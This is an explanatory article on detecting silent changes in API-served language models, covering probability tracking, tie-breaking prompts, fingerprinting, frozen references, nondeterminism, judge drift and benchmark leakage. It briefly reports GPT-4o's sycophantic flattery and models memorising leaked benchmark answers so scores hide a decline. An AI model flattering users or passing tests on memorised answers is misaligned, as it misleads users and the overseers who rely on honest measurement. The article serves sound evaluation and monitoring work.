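AI Stupid Level restarts a detector whenever it changes the test, then waits for ten days of results before the detector can raise an alarm. A fault that begins in those ten days becomes part of the reference for judging later results. Trackers have to change their tests occasionally because a fixed set of tasks becomes less informative as models improve. An operator can connect the old results to the new ones by running both models, or both tests, side by side for a few weeks. With 50 tasks a day, two weeks of overlap would measure the difference between two models only to within about 5 points, and the operator has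 to finish before the company withdraws the old model.

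## Detecting any change in a model served over an API

Daily benchmarks need thousands of runs to detect a small decline, partly because they reduce each long answer to a pass or a fail. It is cheaper to check only whether a model's outputs have changed, without judging whether they are better or worse. The tester stores a sample of outputs from an endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a particular model to other programs) and later compares new outputs with them. Because the comparison is with past outputs, it can reveal a change that affects every replica.

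### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the distance between two sets of answers by counting the positions at which a pair of answers has the same token:

distance = average matches within the old set + average matches within the new set − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose a model used to answer a one-word question with "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, and now gives each answer half the time. Two old answers match 58% of the time, two new ones 50%, and an old and a new one 50%. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the model had not changed, the distance would be zero apart from sampling noise.

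A permutation test shows whether noise could explain the result. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If 10 of 1,000 random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1%.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the method typically had a 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published and found that 11 differed. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but checking hundreds of endpoints every hour would be expensive.

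### Tracking probabilities with a one-letter prompt

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test that uses the model's probabilities instead of the words it picks. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with each answer. To detect a token's probability changing from 40% to 41% by counting how often it appears, a tester would need about 38,000 answers from before the change and 38,000 from after. With log probabilities, the tester can see the change directly as a move from −0.916 to −0.892, although the values fluctuate slightly between identical requests.

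The tester sends the single letter "x" as the prompt, requests one token of output, and repeats this several times in each period. If a token is missing from one response's list, the tester gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The next step is to average each token's log probability over the old responses and over the new ones. The distance between the two periods is

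S = (1/n) × Σ |old averageᵢ − new averageᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens in all the lists. Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Old average | New average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x" | −0.50 | −0.52 | 0.02 |
| "The" | −1.60 | −1.50 | 0.10 |
| "I" | −2.30 | −2.36 | 0.06 |

The distance S is 0.18 / 3 = 0.06. A permutation test then shuffles whole responses between the two periods to show how often noise alone would produce a value that large.

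A one-letter prompt is enough because most changes to a model alter all of its weights and so affect its answers to almost everything. Gao and colleagues found, for example, that training a Llama model on computer code detectably changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia. In Chauvin and colleagues' experiments, prompts of up to 33 tokens did only about one percentage point better than the shortest.

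### How small a change the method can detect

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model by training it for 1 to 512 extra steps, removing a fraction of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They applied it to five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and tried three methods on the resulting 290 versions. The AUC in the table is the chance that a changed model produces a larger distance than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

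| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the overall advantage in accuracy is uncertain, but log-probability tracking is over 2,000 times cheaper. It is also clearly better at detecting very small changes: it reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed about one in 16 to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that changes the weights much less than ordinary training does.

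The annual costs assume one round of prompts an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. For log-probability tracking, a round is a single request, which costs $0.14 a year. Each test in the experiment used ten responses from each version, so at that rate a tester would need ten hours to collect responses from the new version. Sending ten requests an hour would remove most of the delay and still cost less than $2 a year.

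### What 189 endpoints showed

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the weights are public.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the other providers' average rate, they would have had about seven. OpenAI's endpoints seem to have been steadier, but this is little evidence about the Codex complaints of the same autumn, because the OpenAI models the paper discusses are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, not GPT-5-Codex.

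The field study could detect only large changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The method could detect a single step of extra training in the laboratory, but such a step would probably have produced an S far too small to count in the field study.

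The study also compared each day's 24 responses with those of the day before, which makes gradual changes hard to detect. Suppose a provider moves an endpoint to a new version evenly over ten days, and the full change would give an S of 3. Each day would differ from the previous one by about 0.3, so the alarm would never fire. Comparing each day with a fixed baseline would reveal the full change by the tenth day.

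Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. When the researchers asked about some early ones, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one change was probably harmless. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

The main limitation is that most APIs don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to hundreds of models, did so. Anthropic did not offer them at all as of March 2025, according to a survey of eleven providers by Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

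### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

For endpoints that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use border inputs, which are prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each token a score. If only two tokens matter and the first one's score is higher by g, then at temperature T the model picks it with probability

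p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Dividing by a low temperature T magnifies even a tiny gap. The table shows the effect of a model change that raises g by 0.01, for a border input that started at g = 0 and an ordinary prompt that started at g = 2.

| Temperature | Border input, before → after | Ordinary prompt, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 88.1% → 88.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
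| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At temperature 1, detecting the change would take an enormous number of samples with either prompt. At temperature 0.001, a few samples of the border input are enough, because the change shifts its output from an even split between two answers to almost always the same one. The ordinary prompt is useless at this temperature because the model gives the same answer every time, both before and after the change.

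The paper proves a general version of this result. With two tokens, the information from each sample is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (change in g / T)²

With a tie, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so the information grows without limit as T falls. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows, so the information falls to zero.

A tester can find border inputs without access to the model's scores by sending many short random prompts, each three times at temperature zero, and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties between tokens should almost never occur in theory, but computers round the scores, and small variations between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. If the two tokens are equally likely, three attempts produce both 75% of the time. The tester then samples each border input 50 times to record its normal mix of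 answers. Later checks use five border inputs with three samples each.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative reached 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints covering 78 models. They tried 2,000 prompts on each and found at least one border input on 76% of them, or 78% if they included endpoints where they had to pay for some reasoning. They chose only cheap endpoints, so the result may not apply to the most expensive models. On two other endpoints, the model's reasoning was hidden, so they couldn't see the first token it generated.

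In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed that one of these changes was a redirect of requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. A change had to persist for at least four days to count as lasting, so the method as they used it would have been slow to raise an alarm. The distance threshold of 0.5 also suited large changes, since a tie that merely collapses onto one of its two tokens produces a distance of about 0.5.

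Customers can't always choose a low temperature, though. OpenRouter (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. If Anthropic still doesn't return log probabilities, neither of the two cheapest methods works on that model.

### Asking for a random choice

When asked to choose at random, language models tend to favour particular answers, which differ between models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, at an average cost of 21 cents per model. The answers to all 40 combinations of question and language could be used to verify a model's identity with an error rate of 7.3%. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, the error rate was 10.6%.

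These error rates are for telling different models apart, which is easier than noticing a slightly worse version of the same one. Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before answering, because their answers don't come directly from the probabilities for the first token. That excludes many models people now use for difficult work.

A test from October 2026 works on current commercial models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed it for customers who buy access through a reseller and suspect that they are getting a cheaper model. It uses five questions, each with a fixed set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester asks the official endpoint each question 1,000 times and stores the counts, then asks the reseller each question 50 times. A chi-squared test, a standard method for comparing counts, gives a p-value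 for each question, and the following formula combines the five:

T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

The formula gives most weight to small p-values. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the average p-value is 0.4, but the combined p-value is 0.005. This is useful because a new model may differ from the old one on only one of the five questions.

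The researchers tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in all 240 combinations of advertised and substituted model. The evidence against a substitute was always much stronger than any they saw when the endpoint served the right model, even when the substitute came from the same family as the advertised model. For the four models in their cost analysis, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-off cost of 6 to 96 cents for the stored counts.

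A customer could use the same test to compare an official endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. When Miao and colleagues changed the settings but kept the model the same, the test produced many rejections. These are false alarms for someone looking for a dishonest reseller, but someone looking for regressions would want to detect a changed system prompt. The test missed minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, at least 69% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, but almost never missed moderate ones on DeepSeek Flash.

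### Continuous monitoring and the pack

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a service that runs such comparisons every few hours. Each time, it sends an endpoint 800 short requests and compares the answers with a stored baseline. Like the running total described for daily benchmarks, its method of accumulating evidence over time limits false alarms no matter how often someone checks the results.

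In trials on the researchers' own server, the monitor detected a new model version, new serving software and quantization at the next check. It needed 18 hourly checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. The confirmation makes this better evidence than an unexplained alarm, although it doesn't show that the answers got worse.

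The service also publishes a peer comparison. It measures how far each provider's answers are from the pooled answers of the other providers serving the same model, then divides that distance by the median distance. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this score responds to outliers "rather than uniform shifts". It could therefore miss a faulty update that every provider installed, but comparing each endpoint with its own baseline would catch it.

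After an alarm, Stability Monitor makes the latest answers its new baseline, so a regression that nobody repairs becomes part of that baseline, as it does with daily benchmarks.

### How the tests would have handled the incidents

All these methods need a baseline from before the change. Someone who began testing Claude on August 10, 2025, would have included the misrouted requests in the baseline. The test requests also need to go through the software that has the fault.

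| Incident | Test sent to the API | Test sent through the product |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Claude requests, August 2025 | Unlikely at 0.8% of requests, possible at 16% | About the same |
| Faulty token selection, August 2025 | Possible with sampled answers | About the same |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | No | Possibly, except the caching bug |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, if the API had the same update | Almost certainly |
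| Grok's altered prompts on X, 2025 | Only if the API used the same prompt | Probably |

At the August 5 rate, a tester sending one request an hour would have reached a misrouted server about once every five days, and more than four fifths of 24-hour samples would have contained no misrouted request. Detection would have been uncertain even at a rate of 16%. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from a quantized model and 80% from the original, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance.

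Miao and colleagues describe a way to estimate the share of requests that go to another model. In simulations with 500 answers to each question, the estimate was typically off by less than two percentage points, which would be accurate enough to detect a share of 16% but not 0.8%. Estimating the share would be harder in practice, because the long-context servers ran a version of the same Claude model, while the models mixed in the simulations differed much more.

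Log-probability tracking might miss a bug like the faulty token selection. If an API reports the probabilities from before the sampling step, they could look normal while the sampler drops the most likely token. Methods that count the tokens actually chosen could detect the bug, but only if their requests happened to trigger it.

Neither a test nor a benchmark sent to the API would have found anything wrong with Claude Code. Sending the same questions through Claude Code might have revealed the new length limit on the day it appeared, but not the caching bug, unless the test included an hour's pause.

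Most of the cheap tests also check only the start of an answer. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which might not change the first token. These tests could also easily have missed OpenAI's Codex bug, which sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

Testing whole answers costs more but covers such faults better. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. They compared each feature between two sets of texts with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The features that differ also give a clue about what has changed. For instance, a sudden rise in positive emotion might have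 pointed OpenAI towards GPT-4o's flattery, although it could not have shown that the praise was undeserved.

### When a provider recognises the test

A provider could also treat test requests differently from other requests. Hourly requests that send "x" are easy to recognise, and Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could send such requests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Bruckner suggests varying the wording of the questions, but has not yet tested whether a model's answers stay the same when the wording changes. Until someone tests this, the safe approach is to write many versions in advance and record a baseline for each.

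None of the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI involved deception of this kind. Short test requests are more likely to take a different path for innocent reasons. The August 2025 misrouting affected short requests, so a short test could in principle encounter it, but such a test would never reveal a fault that affected only long conversations. Ordinary restrictions can also interrupt a test. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there.

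Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments the strongest protection. These are secure areas of a chip that can prove to a customer which software and weights are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using them reduced throughput by less than 3%. But the proof shows only that the software is the approved version. Anthropic's compiler bug was in software the company had installed deliberately, so the proof would have been valid even though the answers were wrong.

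### Change and deterioration

A detected change may be harmful, harmless or an improvement. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their scores on programming problems. Distance explained only 39% of the variation in the score differences. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart even though both scored below 10%, because there are many ways to get a program wrong.

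Model Equality Testing can also often detect quantization, but how much quantization harms performance depends on the model. In Cai and colleagues' benchmarks, it usually made little difference. A quantized 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original, and did slightly better than the original on a set of difficult science questions. For a small Llama model, however, quantization lowered the score on a mathematics test from 20% to 15%.

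Greater sensitivity makes this problem worse, since a method that can detect a single step of training will also detect many changes that no user would notice. The distance between two versions' distributions of answers is also a poor guide to harm. A new version might phrase everything differently and be just as good. A fault that occasionally makes the model delete a file might barely change the distribution.

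### Letting a cheap alarm start an expensive test

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as an alarm that triggers a more thorough investigation. This would work well with quality tests that are too expensive to run in large numbers every day. At MarginLab's estimated $2 to $3 per programming task, running 50 tasks a day costs $36,500 to $55,000 a year, and detecting a five-point fall takes 31 days of results on each side of a change. A tester could instead run 1,560 tasks once as a baseline, check the probabilities every hour, and run another 1,560 tasks only after an alarm. With one alarm a year, the total would be about $6,200 to $9,400. The tester could also have the result within a day or two of the alarm, and would know which date to use to separate the old results from the new ones.

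The savings depend on keeping false alarms rare. An hourly test at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 440 false alarms a year on an unchanged endpoint. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports a similar failure in a different kind of monitoring, where repeated tests without correction raised false alarms on 67% and 75% of unchanged data streams. Sending a second set of requests soon after an alarm is a cheap way to confirm it before paying for a thousand programming tasks.

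They also depend on genuine changes being rare. An endpoint that changes about once a year suits this method well. Claude Code changes much more often, and a sensitive test sent through it might raise an alarm with every edit to the system prompt. For software like that, a new release is already reason enough to run a quality test. Some routine quality tests are necessary either way, because a shared regression may come from a search tool or another part of the product that the alarm doesn't cover.

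If the quality test finds no decline, the tester can store the new outputs as the baseline for detecting the next change. But the tester should keep comparing quality with the original scores, so that small losses can't build up unnoticed over several changes.

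## Keeping the reference fixed

A frozen copy or a set of old scores can reveal a shared regression only if the reference hasn't changed along with the fleet. This can be hard to ensure, since a company may, for example, run its frozen model on the same faulty servers as the new one or update the model that grades both versions' answers.

### Old weights on new servers

Suppose a coding assistant passed 82% of its test tasks in January. By June, better weights have raised the pass rate by 1 point and a bug in the new serving software has lowered it by 8, so the assistant passes 75%. The company has kept January's weights and serving software, so it has several possible references.

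| Reference | Reference score | June fleet minus reference | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January weights on June's serving software | 74 | +1 | New weights |
| June weights on January's serving software | 83 | −8 | Serving bug |
| January weights on January's serving software | 82 | −7 | Both |
| Score stored in January | 82 | −7 | Both, plus any change in the test |

The first comparison is worse than none, because the company would conclude that its product had improved. If F(w, s) is the score with weights w and serving software s, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark January's and June's versions, the first row is F(w₁, s₁) − F(w₀, s₁). Both terms use the new serving software, so any harm it does equally to both models cancels out. A reference can therefore reveal a fault only if it does not depend on the suspected cause.

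Once a fully separate reference has shown a loss, the first row can rule out the new weights as the cause. It does so reliably only if the bug harms both models equally. Anthropic's compiler bug of August 2025 affected only certain model configurations, so an older model on the same servers might not have had the bug.

The shared cause can be as small as the date in a prompt. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's outputs on different chips. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used two different prompts. This affected both the baseline and the system under test, and changed the measured rate of disagreement between chips by up to 37.6%. The researchers then used the same date in all their tests.

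### A separate deployment or stored outputs

A fully separate frozen deployment is expensive. If one replica needs 32 chips at $3 an hour each, running it for a year costs about $840,000, and each additional version adds about as much. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

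Storing the weights is far cheaper. A trillion 16-bit numbers take up two terabytes, which cost about $480 a year to store at 2 cents per gigabyte per month. A company can store the weights with the serving software and start the old system only when it needs a comparison. Running it for a day on the same 32 chips would cost about $2,300. The company also has to keep chips that can run the old software, and should occasionally check that the system still starts.

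Engineers can use stored outputs without keeping the old system, and no later bug can alter them. At MarginLab's estimated cost per task, collecting answers to 1,560 programming tasks would cost a one-time $3,100 to $4,700. Stored outputs cover only the questions somebody asked at the time. They are enough for routine checks, but a frozen system that engineers can restart is more useful for investigating an alarm.

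### Why identical requests get different answers

Comparing new outputs with stored ones is complicated because an unchanged system can answer the same prompt differently. This happens even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable token and so in theory should always give the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes asking a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

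The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Software for AI chips sets the order partly by batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can change a user's answer.

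Thinking Machines found that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same GPU gave exactly the same result every time, but changing the batch size changed the result. This showed that a common explanation for varying outputs, that parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models.

Hardware and numerical precision can also change a model's score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations with a common 16-bit format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. The competition has only 30 questions, so 9 points is about three questions. On a test of 500 problems, the standard deviation with the 16-bit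 format was 1 point.

In one example, the word "know" led "have" by 49.8% to 43.9% in one run, but "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point in another. After such a switch, the model's reasoning can take a completely different course.

### What exact reproduction would make possible

If an unchanged system reproduced its stored outputs exactly, a single different token would prove that something had changed. At the initial misrouting rate of August 2025, 375 independent requests would have had a 95% chance of including a mismatch, if the wrong servers answered the test prompts even slightly differently. Detecting the same fault through the average success rate would have taken hundreds of thousands of requests. Exact reproduction would also let engineers replay a user's bad answer instead of trying to recreate it.

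Thinking Machines made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical by using batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a separate speed test, the code raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger slowdown when only some requests need exact reproduction. One such request in a batch of 11 slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens a second to 415.

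One system generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in short blocks with a fixed batch shape and discards everything after the first mismatch. It recomputes only the requests that need reproducible output. *CoRun* (2026) instead uses padding to control the shape of each batch, and reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant code.

If an operator uses the recomputation only for test requests, the tests no longer follow the same path as customers' requests. When a bug appears only at certain batch sizes, the recomputation may repair it in the tests while customers still get bad answers. The operator could detect such a bug by counting the repairs, since a sudden increase would point to a fault in the fast path.

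Existing software doesn't reproduce outputs in every situation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the reproducible modes of vLLM and SGLang while varying batch size, how a long prompt was split, and reuse of earlier computation. On a Llama model, outputs matched every time in three of the four configurations. On a Gemma model, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. Their own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and computer-checked proofs support its design, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

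Getting identical results on different chips is harder still. Cooper and colleagues did this on three generations of Nvidia GPU for the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic. Their method doesn't cover the other layers, or chips such as Google's TPUs, so a company that uses several kinds of chip would still need stored outputs for each kind.

As with the other change detectors, a mismatch doesn't show that the answers got worse. A faster way of adding numbers may harmlessly change thousands of answers. Qin and colleagues also point out that a perfectly reproducible system can still be wrong.

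### When the judge changes

If a judge model becomes stricter, an unchanged fleet appears to decline. If the judge becomes more lenient just as the fleet gets worse, the scores don't show the decline.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the effect of such updates by having 12 models mark 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes shifted the average mark.

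| Old judge → new judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Correlation with human marks, a common way to choose a judge, would not have revealed the largest shift, because it ignores a change that lowers every mark equally. The correlation rose from 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6.

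An operator can correct for a changed judge by keeping a fixed set of answers that people have graded, called anchors, and having the current judge mark them again. The anchors never change, so any change in their average mark comes from the judge:

change in quality ≈ change in the fleet's marks − change in the anchors' marks

| What happened | Fleet's marks | Anchors' marks | Estimated change in quality |
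|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judge | 80 → 74 | 70 → 64 | 0 |
| Worse fleet | 80 → 74 | 70 → 70 | −6 |
| Worse fleet and more lenient judge | 80 → 80 | 70 → 76 | −6 |

In Sunkavalli's data, calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average, and to within about 13 points of zero in 95% of cases. Marking 20 anchors with both versions gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 anchors.

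Subtracting one number corrects for a judge's strictness only if that strictness is the same for good and bad answers. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges scored strong essays lower than human markers did, and the gap was smaller for weak essays. A judge like that understates any decline because its scoring becomes less strict as the answers get worse.

Some judge updates cannot be corrected for. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score research proposals. The new Qwen was moderately more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. If that judge scored a fleet, the fleet could deteriorate badly and its average score would hardly change.

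Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge takes over. If all scores have moved together, the operator can calibrate them. If the new judge ranks answers differently, it has to score the old answers again. If it no longer distinguishes good answers from bad, the operator shouldn't use it. The audit has to use the same kind of work as the real test, because the Mistral judge that failed on proposals still worked on code reviews.

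A monitor can also check the judge continuously. *Who Drifted* mixes anchors into the stream of answers and runs separate alarms on the fleet's marks and the anchors' marks. If the anchor alarm fires before the fleet alarm or soon after it, the method attributes the change to the judge. It detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 trials. After a change to a stricter marking prompt, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 trials on one dataset and all 240 on another. When both the judge and the fleet change, the method attributes the change to the judge by design, so the operator has to recalibrate before looking for a regression.

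Keeping one version of the judge, known as pinning, prevents these shifts but doesn't guarantee accurate marks. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a fixed judge can come to agree less with people as users bring new kinds of cases or the company changes its rules. It recommends periodically revising the judge's prompt, using answers that people have graded since the last revision.

A revised prompt is effectively a new judge. If the operator has stored the fleet's old answers as well as their scores, the new judge can score the old and new answers together, and any uniform change in strictness cancels out in the comparison. Without the old answers, the operator has to rely on the anchors.

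### How test questions age

Fixed questions can also become a worse measure over time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on that 500-task programming benchmark. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. If no legitimate solution could pass those 82, legitimate scores could not exceed 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

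The answers had also leaked. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, because the benchmark comes from public software projects that companies use for training. Leakage can turn a decline into an apparent improvement. Suppose an old version honestly passes 60% of tasks, and a new one could pass only 55% but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. Its score is

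0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 55 = 64%

so a 5-point loss looks like a 4-point gain.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but less than five months later, in July, it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that some models had copied solutions from a project's stored history.

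MarginLab's daily tracker uses tasks from this benchmark, but broken tasks do less harm there than on a leaderboard. A task that rejects every correct solution fails every day, so it wastes money without causing a false alarm. A leaked task is more harmful, because the model may still produce a memorized answer after a fault has damaged its reasoning.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits and leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. If scores rose on the full test but fell on the clean subset, that would be a strong sign of leakage.

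High scores make a test less sensitive even when nothing has leaked. On the curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, a loss of capability that lowers one score from 60% to 48% lowers another from 98% to only about 97%. Detecting the first drop takes about 250 runs in each period, and the second about 2,500.

Users' work changes as well. The original SWE-bench tasks came from 12 open-source Python projects, so a regression in another programming language might not affect the score. Testers eventually need new questions, and the new test will be easier or harder than the old one. In June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents. That change alone raised Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76.

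### Linking an old test to a new one

Educational testing has the same problem, because examiners need new questions every year and still want to compare results. A common solution is to include some of the old questions in the new test. If two tests share 20 questions, a company can run version 1 of its model on the old test and version 2 on the new one, then compare the two versions on the shared questions.

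| | Whole test | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, old test | 70% | 60% |
| Version 2, new test | 65% | 50% |

The overall scores suggest a loss of 5 points, but on identical questions the loss is 10. An estimate of version 2's score on the old test is

70 + b × (50 − 60)

where b is the number of points by which the whole score usually changes when the shared score changes by one. If b is 1, version 2 would have scored 60% on the old test. The new test is then 5 points easier, which hid half the decline.

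The company has only one model to test, where examiners have thousands of students, so it has to ask each question repeatedly. With one attempt at each of 20 shared questions, the difference between the versions has a standard error of up to 16 points. Thirty attempts at each question reduce the standard error to below 3 points, although the 20 questions may still represent the whole test poorly. Errors also build up along a chain of tests, as they do in KataGo's ratings. If each of ten links has a standard error of 2 points, the whole chain has a standard error of about 6 points.

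The shared questions are the reference here, and they can leak too. If version 2 has memorised enough of them to score 60%, the calculation shows no decline and makes the new test look 5 points harder. Examiners can compare the shared questions with one another and drop any that have suddenly become easier. But if all of them have leaked, they become easier together, and the comparison can't reveal the leak.

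### When the company retires the old version

Running the old version on both tests is more reliable than linking them, but companies don't keep old versions available forever. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) had warned that providers may retire or update models without notice, which can make it impossible to repeat an evaluation with the same judge.

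Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to them for comparative studies. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, on January 5, 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again someday.

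Preserved weights could help Anthropic's own engineers more than its customers, who don't have them. Even the engineers would miss a serving bug if they ran the old weights on current servers.

Pinned versions have the same gap. A name that always refers to the same weights protects a customer from an unannounced new model, but not from faults like Anthropic's in August 2025, which occurred without any change to the weights. Some names don't even fix the weights. Sunkavalli found that several providers' model names were aliases that could later refer to a different model, and had every judge mark the same 12 essays at intervals to check for a change.

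Customers who want a lasting reference should therefore save a version's full answers, prompts and settings while it is available, and run that version on any new test before its retirement date. They can also use an open-weight model on their own computers as a judge, since no provider can withdraw it. Zhang and Yang identified each of their judges by a hash of its exact revision, so other researchers can check that they have the same one. Customers still have to keep the judge's serving software and settings unchanged, and collect new human grades when the work changes.
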